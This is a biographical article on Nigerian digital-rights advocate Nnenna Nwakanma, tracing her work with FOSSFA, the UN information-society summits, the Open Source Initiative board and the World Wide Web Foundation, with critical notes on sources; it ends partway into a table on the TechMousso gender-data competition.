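# Nnenna Nwakanma: her career from the Free Software and Open Source Foundation for Africa to the World Wide Web Foundation

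## Who is Nnenna Nwakanma, and how did she come to work on technology and development?

Nnenna Nwakanma is a Nigerian advocate for free software, affordable internet access and open data who has long lived in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. Her degrees are in the social sciences, history and international relations. She co-founded the Free Software and Open Source Foundation for Africa (FOSSFA) and sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition. In 2013 she joined the World Wide Web Foundation, which the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee founded with Rosemary Leith, and rose to become its Chief Web Advocate. She worked in several of the settings where Africans tried to get a say in how the internet developed, from the free-software movement to the UN's summits and forums on internet policy.

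Nwakanma came to work on technology and development through free and open-source software (FOSS) and a UN summit. FOSS is software whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it.

| Date | Post or event |
|---|---|
| Before 2005 | Information officer at the Home Health Education Service, a Helen Keller organisation and the African Development Bank |
| February 2003 | FOSSFA launches, with Nwakanma as a co-founder |
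| April 2004 | The African Civil Society on the Information Society launches, with Nwakanma as a co-founder |
| By 2005 | Consultant; represents African civil society on the Digital Solidarity Fund |
| April 2007 | Joins the OSI board |
| By 2009 | Runs the consultancy NNENNA.ORG; chairs FOSSFA's council |
| 1 November 2013 | Joins the Web Foundation as Regional Coordinator for Africa |
| By June 2019 | Interim Policy Director |
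| By 2021 | Chief Web Advocate |
| September 2024 | The Web Foundation closes |

The later dates in her career are more certain. The Web Foundation (2013) announced her appointment on the day she started, and Nweke (2013), in *Nnenna joins World Wide Web Foundation*, reported a day later that she would work from Abidjan. She was Interim Policy Director when GalTalksTech published *Nnenna Nwakanma* (2019). News Express' *Nigeria must target 8bn population global market to remain relevant* reported that she spoke in Lagos in 2021 as Chief Web Advocate. She still had that title in MyData's *Nnenna Nwakanma* (2022). Heise's *Fight against data silos* covered the foundation's closure.

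### Origins, education and first jobs

Nwakanma said in *Creating a Free & Open Internet for All*, an episode of the podcast So This Is My Why, that she comes from eastern Nigeria and grew up in a village without electricity or telephones. This should settle her origin, on which a much-used biography contradicts itself. *Nwakanma Nnenna*, from the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN-convened meeting on internet policy, describes her as "originally from Ivory Coast" near the top and "originally from Nigeria" at the end. The forum reused the text for its 2012 meeting without correcting the contradiction.

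She was probably born in 1975, the year usually given. The podcast's rough transcript has "in the month of March in the middle of 1970", which cannot be right because March is not the middle of the year, but "the middle of the 1970s" would make sense. The name she uses on Facebook and LinkedIn, Nnenna75, also fits 1975. A little doubt remains because, in the same transcript, she talks about attitudes to girls "in the early seventies".

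She also explained on the podcast why the internet came to matter to her. When she was at college, speaking to her father took two weeks. She would phone someone on a Sunday, that person would send word to the village, and her father would come to the phone the following Sunday. Later she helped him open a Yahoo email account, which he used at a cybercafé. She then heard nothing from him for two weeks because he had found the café closed and gone home. When she asked why he had not tried another one, he said his password was at the first. He thought the café was like a post office, the only place where he could collect his mail.

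For Nwakanma, the story is about freedom, because email meant her father was no longer tied to the building that held his postal box. He had been the village's letter writer, writing for his neighbours and fetching the replies from the post office, and once she had trained him, he taught other villagers to use email. She told the story years later, as a practised speaker, and didn't date it, so it is better evidence of what she values in the internet than of when she went online. Her own early uses included running a football team online, where nobody knew she was a girl, and drawing her dresses on the computer because tailors kept misunderstanding her descriptions.

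Three accounts of her education agree on her master's degree, in international law and relations, but differ on the subjects of her three bachelor's degrees. A biographical note in Drossou and Jensen's *Visions in Process II* (2005), a collection of essays by women, most of whom took part in the UN summit, lists social sciences, history and religion. *Nnenna Nwakanma*, a blog biography of June 2009, lists English instead of religion. Open World Forum's *Nnenna Nwakanma*, a speaker's page for an open-source conference, lists sociology, history and humanities, which could cover either religion or English. None of the three names a university or a year.

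The 2005 note also lists her first employers: the Home Health Education Service, the "Helen Keller Foundation" and the African Development Bank, where she worked as "an information, documentation and relations officer". Judging from places and dates, the "Helen Keller Foundation" was most likely Helen Keller Intl, a New York charity for eyesight, health and nutrition then called Helen Keller International. According to Helen Keller Intl's *Côte d'Ivoire* (2025), the charity opened its office in that country in 2001, which fits her residence and the likely dates. The Internet Governance Forum's biography calls her the organisation's Information Officer for Africa. Helen Keller International could well have had such a post, since its *Enhancing CDTI* (2007) shows that it had a regional director for Africa.

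### Africa and the World Summit on the Information Society

The policy debate that Nwakanma joined had begun in 1995. According to her chapter in Drossou and Jensen's book, more than three hundred specialists met that April for an African symposium on telematics, the combination of computing and telecommunications. A month later, African ministers of social and economic development passed a resolution in Addis Ababa on building an African information highway. The result was the African Information Society Initiative, a plan of action for the continent's communications infrastructure under the UN Economic Commission for Africa. Nwakanma later advised on the initiative.

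The plan was a response to the digital divide, the gap between people who have usable internet access and people who do not. African campaigners described the gap in different ways. In May 2003 a group of them told the UN, in Africa Civil Society Organizations' *Contributions to the working documents for the Draft Declaration of Principles* (2003), that it was first of all social, economic and political, and asked for action on illiteracy and debt. Six weeks later, the African civil society caucus' *African Caucus Input* named the continent's poor infrastructure as the main constraint. David Souter, a specialist in communications policy, pointed out in *African Participation in WSIS* (2004) that schemes to "bridge" the divide tend to assume it stays the same, while in practice better-off people keep getting newer technology as poorer people catch up with the old. He also thought the evidence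 that computers and telephones produce growth in poor countries was thin, and that many of the hopes of the time rested on untested assumptions.

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) gave African groups a place to press these arguments. It met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005, after long preparatory talks. For the first time at a UN summit, the organisers invited companies and civil society to join governments in the preparations. People in the field use the term multistakeholder policymaking when governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society all take part. The first regional meeting took place in Bamako, Mali, in May 2002. Nwakanma put the attendance at about 2,000 people, with delegations from 51 African countries. Ministers there set up a coordinating bureau with five members from government, three from civil society and two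 from business, according to *Pan African Civil Society on Information Society History* (2016).

Africa had an advantage on paper, with more than a quarter of the world's states and less than a seventh of its people. Souter argued that economic and political weight counted for far more than the number of states. Drawing on an earlier study of developing countries in technology negotiations, he added that they were also weak because few had enough technical and policy analysts, ministries did not talk to one another, and governments left the companies and campaigners who knew the subject out of their delegations. Much of the preparatory time then went to arguing about whether anyone but governments should have a say.

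Nwakanma described the same problem from an attendee's point of view. To reach the Geneva summit, she wrote, an African campaigner needed a scholarship, a Swiss visa, often transit visas, and one of the entry cards that the organisers had rationed. Security staff found a Bible in her bag and were unsure whether to let it through. She also criticised civil society, to which she belonged. She thought it was the weakest of the partners, and that it depended too much on money from governments and companies for either to find it credible. It also had more support abroad than at home. She still wanted the partnerships, but she warned that campaigners could lose their independence through them.

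### The two networks

After these meetings, African campaigners wanted a permanent organisation. They had kept up their discussions by email after Bamako and met in Addis Ababa in November 2002 for training in technology policy. At the Geneva summit, their delegates held an election to form the African Civil Society on the Information Society (ACSIS), which they launched in Tunis on 13 April 2004. AllAfrica's *Africa Civil Society on the Information Society (Geneva)* dates its founding to June 2003, but the summit's calendar lists no Geneva meeting that month, so December is much more likely.

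The biographies call Nwakanma a co-founder of the network, and she was certainly close to its centre. The day before the network's first anniversary, she posted a progress report, *ACSIS is One !* (2005), to the summit's civil-society mailing list. By then, members headed the international caucuses on youth, on media and on science and technology. They had run a civil-society forum at the start of the second African regional conference, in Accra, and had drawn up action plans that reached to 2015. They had no secretariat and were still looking for a host country. The report is celebratory, with a very long list of partners and nothing about budgets. Nwakanma's own share of the work is hard to identify because she wrote about the network and hardly at all about herself.

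Much less is documented about the Africa Network of Information Society Actors (ANISA). The biographies from 2005 and 2009 list Nwakanma among its co-founders but give no founding date, members or activities.

### The Digital Solidarity Fund

Nwakanma's biographies also connect her with the Digital Solidarity Fund, which came out of one of the bitterest disputes of the summit. President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal proposed "digital solidarity" at a preparatory meeting in February 2003, according to the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that organised the summit. Lameck (2017), in *Digital Solidarity Fund*, traced African support for the idea to a civil-society gathering in Bamako in 2000. Supporters wanted new money for networks in poor countries. Sceptics doubted that another global fund would be manageable or do much good. According to Souter, the dispute helped bring the preparations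 close to breakdown just before Geneva. Governments handed the question to a task force.

According to the APC (the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of internet campaigners), consumers in North America and Europe would each give a small voluntary sum under the Senegalese proposal. The fund adopted the principle of "one percent for digital solidarity", according to *Global Digital Solidarity Fund* (2007), its own account of its structure. A public body buying computers or telecoms services would write a clause into the tender under which the winning supplier would pay 1 percent of the contract's value to the fund.

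Negotiators accepted the fund in February 2005 as a voluntary addition to existing finance, UN News (2005) reported, and it opened in Geneva the next month. At the launch, the Swiss foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, said it would support projects in local communities as well as infrastructure, according to Swissinfo's *Support grows for cyber solidarity*. By 2009 the fund was failing, and Charles Geiger, writing from a UN address in *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing* (2009), insisted that the summit had never created it. Governments had not wanted a new fund with a heavy administration, he wrote, so Wade and a group from Geneva had built one alongside the summit. Geiger thought that making it a private foundation in Geneva, with staff on Swiss salaries, had been a mistake. The fund closed that year.

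It is unclear whether Nwakanma was the fund's vice president. She is given that title in the Internet Governance Forum's biography, but the footnotes show that the text came from an open-edit online encyclopaedia, where the claim has no source. In the biographies of 2005 and June 2009, she only "represents" African civil society on the fund. Civil society did have places on the foundation's board, so she could have been vice president. But when an interviewer asked about her work in October 2009, she said only that she was "actively involved" with the fund. Without a board list or minutes, it is only safe to say that she represented African civil society there.

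### The United Nations and NNENNA.ORG

Accounts of her UN work have been similarly inflated. Athena40's *Nnenna Nwakanma* states both that she "worked for the United Nations for 15 years" and that she has over 15 years of experience "working with" the UN system. The second is almost certainly right, because no UN body appears among her known employers and the African Development Bank is not part of the UN. If the 15 years cover summits, advisory work and forums, starting with the WSIS preparations of 2002, they would run to about 2017, which fits a biography written after she had been Interim Policy Director.

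In this period she earned at least part of her living as a consultant. By 2005 she was advising governments, companies, civil-society groups and development organisations, and by 2009 she was doing so through her own firm, NNENNA.ORG. In DVV International's October 2009 interview, *Moving Things Forward*, she described the work as helping governments to make, carry out and evaluate technology policy, and training people to use the results. Her recent projects were in online learning, online government services and the quality of education. Clients who wanted online learning asked her first about electricity, then about teachers who were badly paid and had no computer training, and then about equipment and money. "There are lots of questions, but not yet enough answers," she said. She saw herself as "a human development activist who uses ICT to drive her passions", and was surprised that people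 still classed her as a technology person.

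## What did she do in the free-software movement?

### How FOSSFA began

FOSSFA came out of the same preparations for the UN summit as the African civil-society network. It began at the Addis Ababa workshop of November 2002, which more than 80 people from 24 African countries attended. Their action plan included a task force on free and open-source software, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Viva African Civil Society Building an Inclusive Information Society!* (2002). ICANNWiki's *FOSSFA* calls it the Open Source Task Force for Africa. The task force became FOSSFA in February 2003, at a preparatory meeting for the summit in Geneva.

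FOSSFA's later press release, *FOSS advocacy in Africa receives a big boost* (2009), gives the foundation a grander origin, tracing it to the "Bamako Bureau" of the African Information Society Initiative and to a mandate that African governments gave the Economic Commission in 1995. The two accounts are compatible, because the bureau, which dated from the 2002 Bamako meeting, had given the Addis Ababa workshop its mandate, according to Nweke (2010), in *Idlelo 4*. But the 1995 mandate covered the continent's whole information plan and came eight years before FOSSFA, so it is a stretch to read it as a government request for a free-software foundation.

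Nwakanma's role in founding FOSSFA is hard to determine. Her biographies call her a co-founder, but Bildad Kagai, its coordinator in Nairobi, spoke for the organization at the start. IT World Canada's *Foundation aims to spur open source in Africa* quoted him at the launch. He was also FOSSFA's speaker on a panel at the Geneva summit that December. Uimonen announced the panel to campaigners in *Open Source at ICT4D Forum at WSIS*.

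The earliest dated link between Nwakanma and the foundation is from 17 March 2004. That day she posted *FOSS in Africa* (2004), a news item about a workshop for more than 60 developers in Namibia, to the summit's civil-society mailing list. The item ended with FOSSFA's web address. Nicholas Kimolo also used the title of co-founder when he signed *Reporting from WSIS*, a message from the Tunis summit in November 2005. Nwakanma was most likely part of a fairly large founding group led by Kagai.

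In June 2003 Baroness Amos, then Britain's development minister, told the UK Parliament that her department was consulting FOSSFA through its programmes on computers in education and internet access in Africa. The department was also considering an action plan from FOSSFA, but she did not promise any money.

### The case to governments

FOSSFA's charter committed it to lobbying for open-source software, and its easiest argument was about money. Owners of proprietary software keep the source code private and sell licences to use the program. South Africa's government was spending 3 billion rand (then about $352 million) a year on such licences, according to IT World Canada. Senegal's administration spent about $1 million a year on software. In Ghana, the chairman of the committee drafting the national technology policy complained about how much the civil service paid for licences.

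Switching would save less than the full bills given here, because a ministry that changes its software also has to convert files, retrain staff and pay for support. South Africa's state IT agency hoped to save several billion rand, which must have meant over several years, since the whole annual bill was 3 billion. Senegal's bill was so small that cost alone was a weak reason to switch.

The argument about local business was better because it did not depend on the size of the bill. Mojalefa Moseki, the agency's chief information officer, pointed out that most suppliers of open-source software in South Africa were local firms, so money spent on it would tend to stay in the country. Another argument concerned skills, since a programmer in Nairobi can learn from a free program's code, adapt it and sell the result without asking a foreign company. Kagai wanted programmers to meet through FOSSFA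 and develop solutions "from within rather than from without". He admitted that the benefits were "a bit fuzzy at the moment" but expected large savings and new jobs.

Governments were interested but cautious. South Africa's draft policy recommended open-source software where analysis showed it was the right choice. Ghana was considering it for schools, research institutes and the less critical parts of the civil service. Kenya had a favourable draft policy, while Nigeria lagged behind.

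Microsoft responded by giving software away. In May 2002 South Africa's education ministry signed a deal that gave all 32,000 public schools free and permanent use of Microsoft Office, some educational programs and server products. It also gave them the right to upgrade Windows, which was of little use to schools that didn't already have a copy. The company made similar offers to the Nigerian government. Such offers appealed to ministries because every school got well-known software without a licence bill. The deal addressed FOSSFA's argument about cost but not its arguments about business and skills, because the code was still closed and came from a foreign supplier.

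In November 2002, SchoolNet Namibia, a volunteer organisation trying to get every Namibian schoolchild onto a computer and the internet, turned down Microsoft's offer of donated software and networking hardware, probably because it already ran its whole system on Linux, the best-known free operating system. The gift would have left it with a second system to maintain and a supplier who could start charging later.

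Piracy also weakened the cost argument for free software, because an office that copies its programs illegally saves nothing by switching. In *IDLELO 7*, James Wire (2016) recalled that in almost two decades of promoting Linux in Uganda he met stiff resistance from IT professionals in government and business, some of it for valid reasons. He listed laws against piracy and stricter licence enforcement by proprietary software companies among the things that slowly changed their minds.

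As FOSSFA's chair, Nwakanma made a cultural argument for free software, saying in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Software free West Africa* (2016) that it "corresponds to our culture of sharing in West Africa". She added that with free software the number of computers becomes irrelevant. That is true of licence fees, which an office no longer pays for each machine, but the machines still cost money. Her cultural argument is harder to accept. The same article describes use of free software in West Africa as marginal and local production as low, so a habit of sharing was clearly not enough to spread it.

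*FOSSFA wants African leaders to embrace FOSS* (eGov, 2006) reports that FOSSFA called on every African government to adopt open standards and open file formats, as well as changing their software. This was sensible because programs from any maker can read a document in an open format, so a government that uses open formats can change supplier without losing its archives. Progress on the software itself was slow. After FOSSFA's conference in Nairobi that year, one of the speakers, the head of a South African open-source centre, told Haarhoff that Africa still had "a long way to go" (*Inching toward open source*, 2006).

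### Council Chair and the Idlelo conferences

FOSSFA's main public event was Idlelo, a conference it held every two years. The name means "common grazing ground" in the southern African languages Xhosa and Zulu. FOSSFA organised the first one with the UN Economic Commission for Africa and a software project at the University of the Western Cape, according to Linux Today's *Idlelo2 FOSS Conference in Kenya*.

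| Conference | Place | Date | Nwakanma's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idlelo 1 | Cape Town | 2004 | No recorded office |
| Idlelo 2 | Nairobi | 2006 | No recorded office |
| Idlelo 3 | Dakar | March 2008 | Council Chair |
| Idlelo 4 | Accra | May 2010 | Re-elected as chair |
| Idlelo 5 | Abuja | March 2012 | Term due to end |
| Idlelo 6 | Nairobi | March 2014 | At the Web Foundation |
| Idlelo 7 | Kampala | August 2016 (announced) | At the Web Foundation |
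| Idlelo 8 | Durban | September 2018 (announced) | At the Web Foundation |

FOSSFA also chose its leaders at Idlelo. Members elected a council, which picked an executive from its own ranks, according to Linux Magazine's *Making the Knowledge Economy Work for Africa*. Nwakanma first appears as chair in reports of the Dakar conference, such as Bizcommunity's *FOSSFA Conference roots for Knowledge Economy*. Since elections took place at the conferences, she probably won the post in Dakar, although she could have held it since Nairobi.

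The Dakar meeting brought together more than 400 people. According to Linux Magazine, it stood out from similar conferences because small technology companies, training institutes and trade associations attended alongside the usual officials and campaigners. InWEnt, a German government-backed training organisation, sponsored sessions on skills and on how to make a living from free software. Jon "maddog" Hall, a well-known American Linux advocate, gave a long workshop on running a free-software business. A Google employee urged the audience to apply for the company's summer scholarships for student programmers, which very few Africans had taken up. So by 2008 FOSSFA was doing some of what Kagai had promised in 2003, at least in bringing programmers and firms together.

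The theme in Accra two years later was "Development with ownership". Mitchell (2010), in *4th African Conference on FOSS and the Digital Commons*, passed on a message containing Nwakanma's plans to an international group of mapping programmers. She planned three days of practical training, including examinations for a Linux qualification and courses on moving an organisation to free software. These would be followed by an informal day for the community, FOSSFA's annual meeting and a day on online government with ministers from across Africa. Three months before the opening, she was still looking for sponsors.

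During the conference she led a visit to a factory where Omatek, a Nigerian company, assembled about 200 computers a day, Nweke reported. She appealed to African governments to buy from firms like it because they employed Africans, applying the same argument about local business to hardware. Omatek was not a free-software company, and it usually installed both Microsoft's and open-source systems so that customers could choose.

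FOSSFA re-elected her in Accra without an opponent. Its regions nominated 21 council members, who then elected the executive. Katim Touray of the Gambia became her vice-chairman, an Egyptian became secretary general, and a Ugandan became treasurer. Her new term was to last until the next Idlelo conference, in 2012.

### FOSSWAY

FOSSFA's most ambitious project in these years was FOSS Advocacy for West Africa, or FOSSWAY. In February 2009 the foundation announced a grant towards it from the Open Society Initiative for West Africa, part of George Soros's network of foundations. FOSSFA called FOSSWAY a one-million-dollar project but did not give the size of the grant, so the million may have been a budget rather than money already received. FOSSFA planned to promote free software in schools, universities, the media and government policy through research, training, competitions and roadshows.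 Nwakanma said she hoped the project would support business and schools as well as the foundation's lobbying.

The research mattered most. Nii Amon Dsane, who coordinated FOSSFA's secretariat, wanted a study of what universities and schools needed, and another of the total cost of owning free software, meaning everything a user pays over the life of a program, including training and support. The argument from 2003 was incomplete without the cost study. Six years after its launch, FOSSFA was still planning to find out how much free software would save an African institution.

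According to the Open Source Initiative's *West Africa to invest in FOSS Study*, FOSSFA and its funder invited bids for research in Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and Cape Verde. They offered up to $65,000, and the results were to be in English and French. Neither the study nor a final report on FOSSWAY seems to have appeared.

FOSSWAY produced a prize for African journalists who wrote about free software. FOSSFA ran it with the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and Nwakanma attended the ceremony in Accra in May 2010, ITREALMS (2010) reported. The winner was Remmy Nweke, who also wrote the fullest account of that conference and of her re-election. His enthusiasm for FOSSFA should therefore be treated with some caution, though there is no reason to doubt the names and offices he lists. Some of the training in Accra may also have been FOSSWAY's work, since it matches the plan. Even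 so, a prize and a call for bids are little for a project of that size to have produced.

### On the board of the Open Source Initiative

Nwakanma joined the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which chose its own members, before she appears in the sources as chair of FOSSFA. On 18 April 2007, the OSI's president, Michael Tiemann, proposed expanding the board to ten seats and giving her the new one, and the directors present agreed unanimously (Open Source Initiative, *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, April 18, 2007*, 2007). New directors served a first year on trial, and in April 2008 the board confirmed her for the rest of a three-year term (Open Source Initiative, 2008).

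Her recorded contributions are few. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Wednesday, July 11, 2007* (2007) report that she "gave her perspective on membership in Africa" after a colleague's presentation on membership and user groups, but do not record what that perspective was. At the same meeting, the directors argued over whether to judge new licences only by the Open Source Definition, and rejected the idea by four votes to two. Nwakanma had joined more than an hour late and is not among the six whose votes are recorded.

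The Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Saturday, February 27, 2010* (2010) give a much fuller record of a meeting in Raleigh, North Carolina. The board was discussing licences that copied one another, such as the one the Japanese company Ricoh had made by replacing certain words in the Mozilla Public License. Directors considered whether the OSI could offer standard wording, or look after the texts on behalf of their "stewards", the organisations responsible for them. Nwakanma said the first step was to engage the stewards. She also wanted a licensing "constituency" alongside the licensing committee, presumably to give people who used the licences a voice. The board decided to approach the stewards, though not necessarily because of her, since the licensing committee was already considering something similar.

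She also told the board about the online-government sessions she was preparing for Accra, and asked whether the OSI could use studies from another of its projects. She suggested dividing open-source policy into subjects such as telecommunications, infrastructure and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together). Her two roles overlapped in this work. The OSI's website had also given FOSSFA some publicity after the foundation had a booth at OSCON, a large American open-source convention, in 2009. Visitors found drums and xylophones there instead of new gadgets, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Africa’s Lessons for OSCON*, an unsigned post that Nwakanma may well have written. FOSSFA's representative reported that the booth had shifted the convention's focus from business to development, which seems exaggerated.

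The OSI's difficulties help explain why there is so little record of her work there. Tiemann told the Raleigh meeting that the board had spent much of 2009 regaining the organisation's corporate status. The committee on policy and economic development, which was closest to her interests, had not met since the board set it up.

Her time as a director ended on 31 March 2010. In that month's election, the board gave a second term to Alolita Sharma, who had joined on the same day as Nwakanma, but Nwakanma was not listed as a candidate. The directors made her an emeritus member from 1 April, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Sunday, March 7, 2010* (2010), and one of them, Andrew Oliver, said he would miss her "positive participation". Tiemann asked her to write to him if she wanted to stay on as an observer. She evidently did, because she attended as an observer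 in November, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Wednesday, November 3, 2010* (2010). It is unclear when she stopped being one.

### FOSSFA after Nwakanma

She was still FOSSFA's chair in February 2011, when she endorsed a statement that Nigeria would host the fifth Idlelo, according to ITREALMS's *FOSSFA, OSFON take Idlelo-5 to Abuja’12* (2011). Her term was due to end at that conference, and the programme on the Fedora Project's wiki listed a FOSSFA assembly on the opening day, 19 March 2012. She most likely stepped down then. The Mozilla Foundation's *A spotlight on Mozilla Fellow Seun Ojedeji* confirms that Ojedeji, a Nigerian network engineer, became council chair at some point, and an undated list on ICANNWiki shows Nwakanma as an ordinary council member under him. If he did not take over in 2012, the next opportunity was the election that FOSSFA's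 *Idlelo 6 Conference Programme* (2014) scheduled for 28 March 2014. By then Nwakanma had been at the Web Foundation for almost five months.

The foundation carried on without her for several years. The seventh Idlelo, in 2016, had the support of Uganda's ministry of technology and national IT authority, and the organisers expected more than 500 delegates, according to CIO Africa's *Uganda plays host to 7th African conference*. Wire wrote that Ugandan campaigners had given up on their government taking an active part after nearly a decade of effort, before its IT authority began to pursue a free-software policy. FOSSFA had sought this kind of official backing since 2003, and it came after Nwakanma had left the chair.

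FOSSFA is probably no longer active. Ellak.gr's *IDLELO 8* advertised its last known plan, an eighth Idlelo in Durban in September 2018. A later European Commission factsheet from Interoperable Europe describes its conferences in the past tense. The same factsheet lists OSCAfest, a newer African open-source festival that began in 2019. In 2023, OSCAfest and the events around it attracted more than 2,000 people, about five times the attendance at Dakar.

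## What did she do at the World Wide Web Foundation, and what has she done since?

The World Wide Web Foundation was a small organisation with a famous founder. When it started in 2009, just over 20 percent of the world's people were online. It published research, lobbied governments and companies, and ran coalitions on issues such as the price of internet access. At one point it had about 30 employees, who worked mainly from Washington, London and Jakarta. Nwakanma told GalTalksTech in 2019 that she worked from home, with teams "scattered across the continents".

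### Her hiring

Nwakanma explained on So This Is My Why how she got the job. Around 2012 she wrote what she called a book, and noticed that the Web Foundation had sponsored it. That year, in Stockholm, the foundation's chief executive was asking people for ideas about the future of the web ahead of the web's 25th anniversary, and Nwakanma volunteered hers. They met again in South Africa, where the chief executive wanted her opinion of a professor the foundation was thinking of hiring. The foundation then asked her to help draft the terms of reference for a policy job. It interviewed her but hired someone else. It told her this while she was teaching an internet governance course in Durban, and in the same conversation asked her to join anyway.

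She seems to be the only source for this story, and she was unsure of some dates and places. But people don't usually make up stories about failing to get a job, and this one explains why someone with her interest in policy started in a regional post.

Nwakanma became the Web Foundation's Regional Coordinator for Africa in November 2013. A week earlier, she had spoken for civil society at the opening of the Internet Governance Forum in Bali, to more than 2,000 participants from 111 countries, according to the Web Foundation. Anne Jellema, then the chief executive, called her appointment "a real coup", Nweke reported. Her job was to build partnerships across Africa, including for the Alliance for Affordable Internet and the Web We Want, a human-rights campaign.

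### From regional coordinator to Chief Web Advocate

She still had the regional post in July 2016. By August 2018 she was Interim Policy Director, according to Pulse's *Nana Addo named among 2018 Most Influential leaders in digital gov't*. A biography that the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB updated on 3 September 2018 lists her as "Acting Policy Director", which must be the same job. In July 2019 the Web Foundation (2019) announced that Emily Sharpe, a privacy manager at Facebook, would take over from her in September, while Nwakanma would stay on the leadership team. She therefore ran policy for at least a year, five years after the foundation had turned her down for a policy job.

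She probably became Chief Web Advocate when Sharpe arrived. The conference organiser eLearning Africa lists that title beside sessions she took part in during October 2019, although it could have updated the page later. *Media Requests*, the Web Foundation's undated list of spokespeople, also gives her that title. The list includes Sharpe and the chief executive, Adrian Lovett, so it dates from between September 2019 and March 2022, when Lovett left.

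The podcast So This Is My Why introduced her as the foundation's "former Interim Director", but it must have dropped the word "Policy" from her old title. She almost certainly never ran the whole organisation. Lovett had been chief executive since 2017 when she recorded the episode in about 2021 (she spoke of the foundation's past 12 years). When he left, Josema Alonso, the director of strategy and operations, became interim chief executive, according to the Web Foundation (2022).

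### The Alliance for Affordable Internet

The Alliance for Affordable Internet was less than a month old when Nwakanma arrived at the Web Foundation. It had launched in Abuja on 7 October 2013 with the foundation as its secretariat, according to A4AI (2013). Its global sponsors were Google, the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic investor) and the British and American aid agencies. Its members included Facebook, Microsoft, Cisco and the Association for Progressive Communications. By late 2015 it had more than 70 members.

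The alliance tried to lower prices by changing the rules for telecoms companies. Nwakanma set out its strategy in the Web Foundation interview *Nnenna Nwakanma on the Web in Africa* (2015). Governments would publish clear national broadband plans and license operators on equal terms, so that customers had a choice of provider. They would also allocate spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks use, fairly and competitively. Companies would share infrastructure instead of each paying to build its own. Schools, libraries and community centres would provide shared access for people who still couldn't afford a connection, especially in rural areas. Much of this would help companies as well as their customers, which probably explains why Google and the campaigners could both belong to the alliance.

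It is hard to tell how much the alliance achieved. In 2016 the ITU honoured the Web Foundation for its work on access, naming the alliance and two other programmes. According to the award text, the foundation changed policies and practices in more than 10 countries in two years, "affecting over 2 billion people". The second figure is close to meaningless, because the foundation worked in 70 countries and 2 billion must include most of the people living in them. The figure of 10 countries is more believable for a lobbying group.

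Nwakanma represented the alliance's work in Africa, while Sonia Jorge was its executive director. The Web Foundation's *Interview Requests*, an early list of people journalists could approach, gives Jorge that title and lists Nwakanma as a contact on the web in Africa, affordability and human rights online. Any change in a country's rules would have been the work of many people.

### The Web We Want and the African initiatives

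The Web We Want campaigned for human rights on and through the web. The podcast's host credited Nwakanma with being behind it, and she didn't object, but the foundation listed Renata Avila as the campaign's manager. The host also asked how the foundation had helped Brazil pass the Marco Civil, its law on internet users' rights, in April 2014. Nwakanma credited millions of people and praised multistakeholder policymaking, but she named nothing the foundation had done. She was in São Paulo when the president signed the law, and she spoke at the international conference there that week. The law had strong support inside Brazil, so it would be unwise to credit the campaign for it.

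According to her Open Government Partnership biography, written soon after the 2016 competition described below, she also "works to drive forward" four African initiatives. Her 2018 CCCB biography has nearly the same words in the past tense. The Africa Data Consensus was a statement of principles on producing and sharing data about the continent, and the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms was a similar statement about human rights online. The Africa Open Data Conference and the Africa Open Data Network brought together people who wanted governments to publish data for anyone to use.

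"Drive forward" could mean that she drafted a text, raised money or spoke in favour. She was very likely involved in all four efforts, since she worked on open data and internet rights across Africa for the foundation. But they were joint efforts, and there is no good evidence that she led any of them or that they changed what governments did.

### The Contract for the Web

The foundation's most prominent project during her time there was the Contract for the Web, a set of commitments for governments, companies and citizens. Berners-Lee launched it as a short list of principles in Lisbon in November 2018, and the foundation published the full text a year later. It was meant to address problems such as the abuse of personal data, false news and political manipulation. The German and French governments, Google and Facebook all backed the principles.

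Nwakanma was in charge of policy at the launch and for most of the year it took to turn the principles into a full text. She must have had a considerable part in that work, although the foundation convened outside experts to draft the text and Sharpe had taken over by the time it came out. On the podcast she described the contract as a continuation of the Web We Want.

The contract's main weakness was that it was voluntary. A company could sign it for the publicity and carry on as before. The Web Foundation (2021) called it the "first ever global plan of action to create a better web" and promised a next phase, with examples of good policy and new solutions to technical problems. Three years later the founders wrote that the threats to the web had increased, so by their own account the contract had not fixed the problem it was written for. They blamed social media's business model for turning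 people's data into a commodity and concentrating power. Facebook had been one of the contract's early backers.

### TechMousso

Nwakanma's own work is best documented for TechMousso, a 2016 competition in Abidjan. "Mousso" means "woman" in Bambara, a West African language. The competition aimed to get Ivorian programmers and women's organisations to build tools with gender data, statistics that show how women's lives differ from men's. The Web Foundation led the project in Côte d'Ivoire. Its main partners were the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, and Data2X, a gender data programme at the UN Foundation.

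Katherine Vaughn of the aid agency gave much of the credit to the Ivorian team that ran the competition. The only member she named was Nwakanma, whom she called "one of Africa's leading internet advocates" (Vaughn, 2017, *Seven Lessons Learned from Launching Our First Gender Data Competition*). According to the CCCB biography, Nwakanma headed the project, which is very likely true, since she was the foundation's representative in Abidjan.

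The organisers began with a workshop, where they asked more than 60 representatives of government and civil society what they needed. The answers became the themes of the competition, such as health, education and legal rights. About 80 teams entered. According to the Web Foundation's *Mafubo win the first gender data competition in Abidjan* (2016), 40 of them reached the semi-finals and 20 the final in July. The judges then divided $25,000 among the best ten. The Web Foundation had announced that the African Development Bank, the phone company Orange and the national statistics institute would help train the teams in the weeks before the final.

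Teams mixed technical and other skills. The Web Foundation's *TechMousso* (2016) lists the members of seven teams of three. Maurice Communications, for example, had a lawyer, a marketing specialist and a computer engineer. Three of the seven teams came from the Ivorian branch of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia. Every team had to include at least one woman, but the organisers may not have enforced this strictly, since the three members listed for Cerco, which was working on domestic violence, all have men's names.

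Johnson (2017), in *Gender Data Solutions Go Local*, described the three main winners and three other projects six months after the final:

| Project | Purpose | Position in January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
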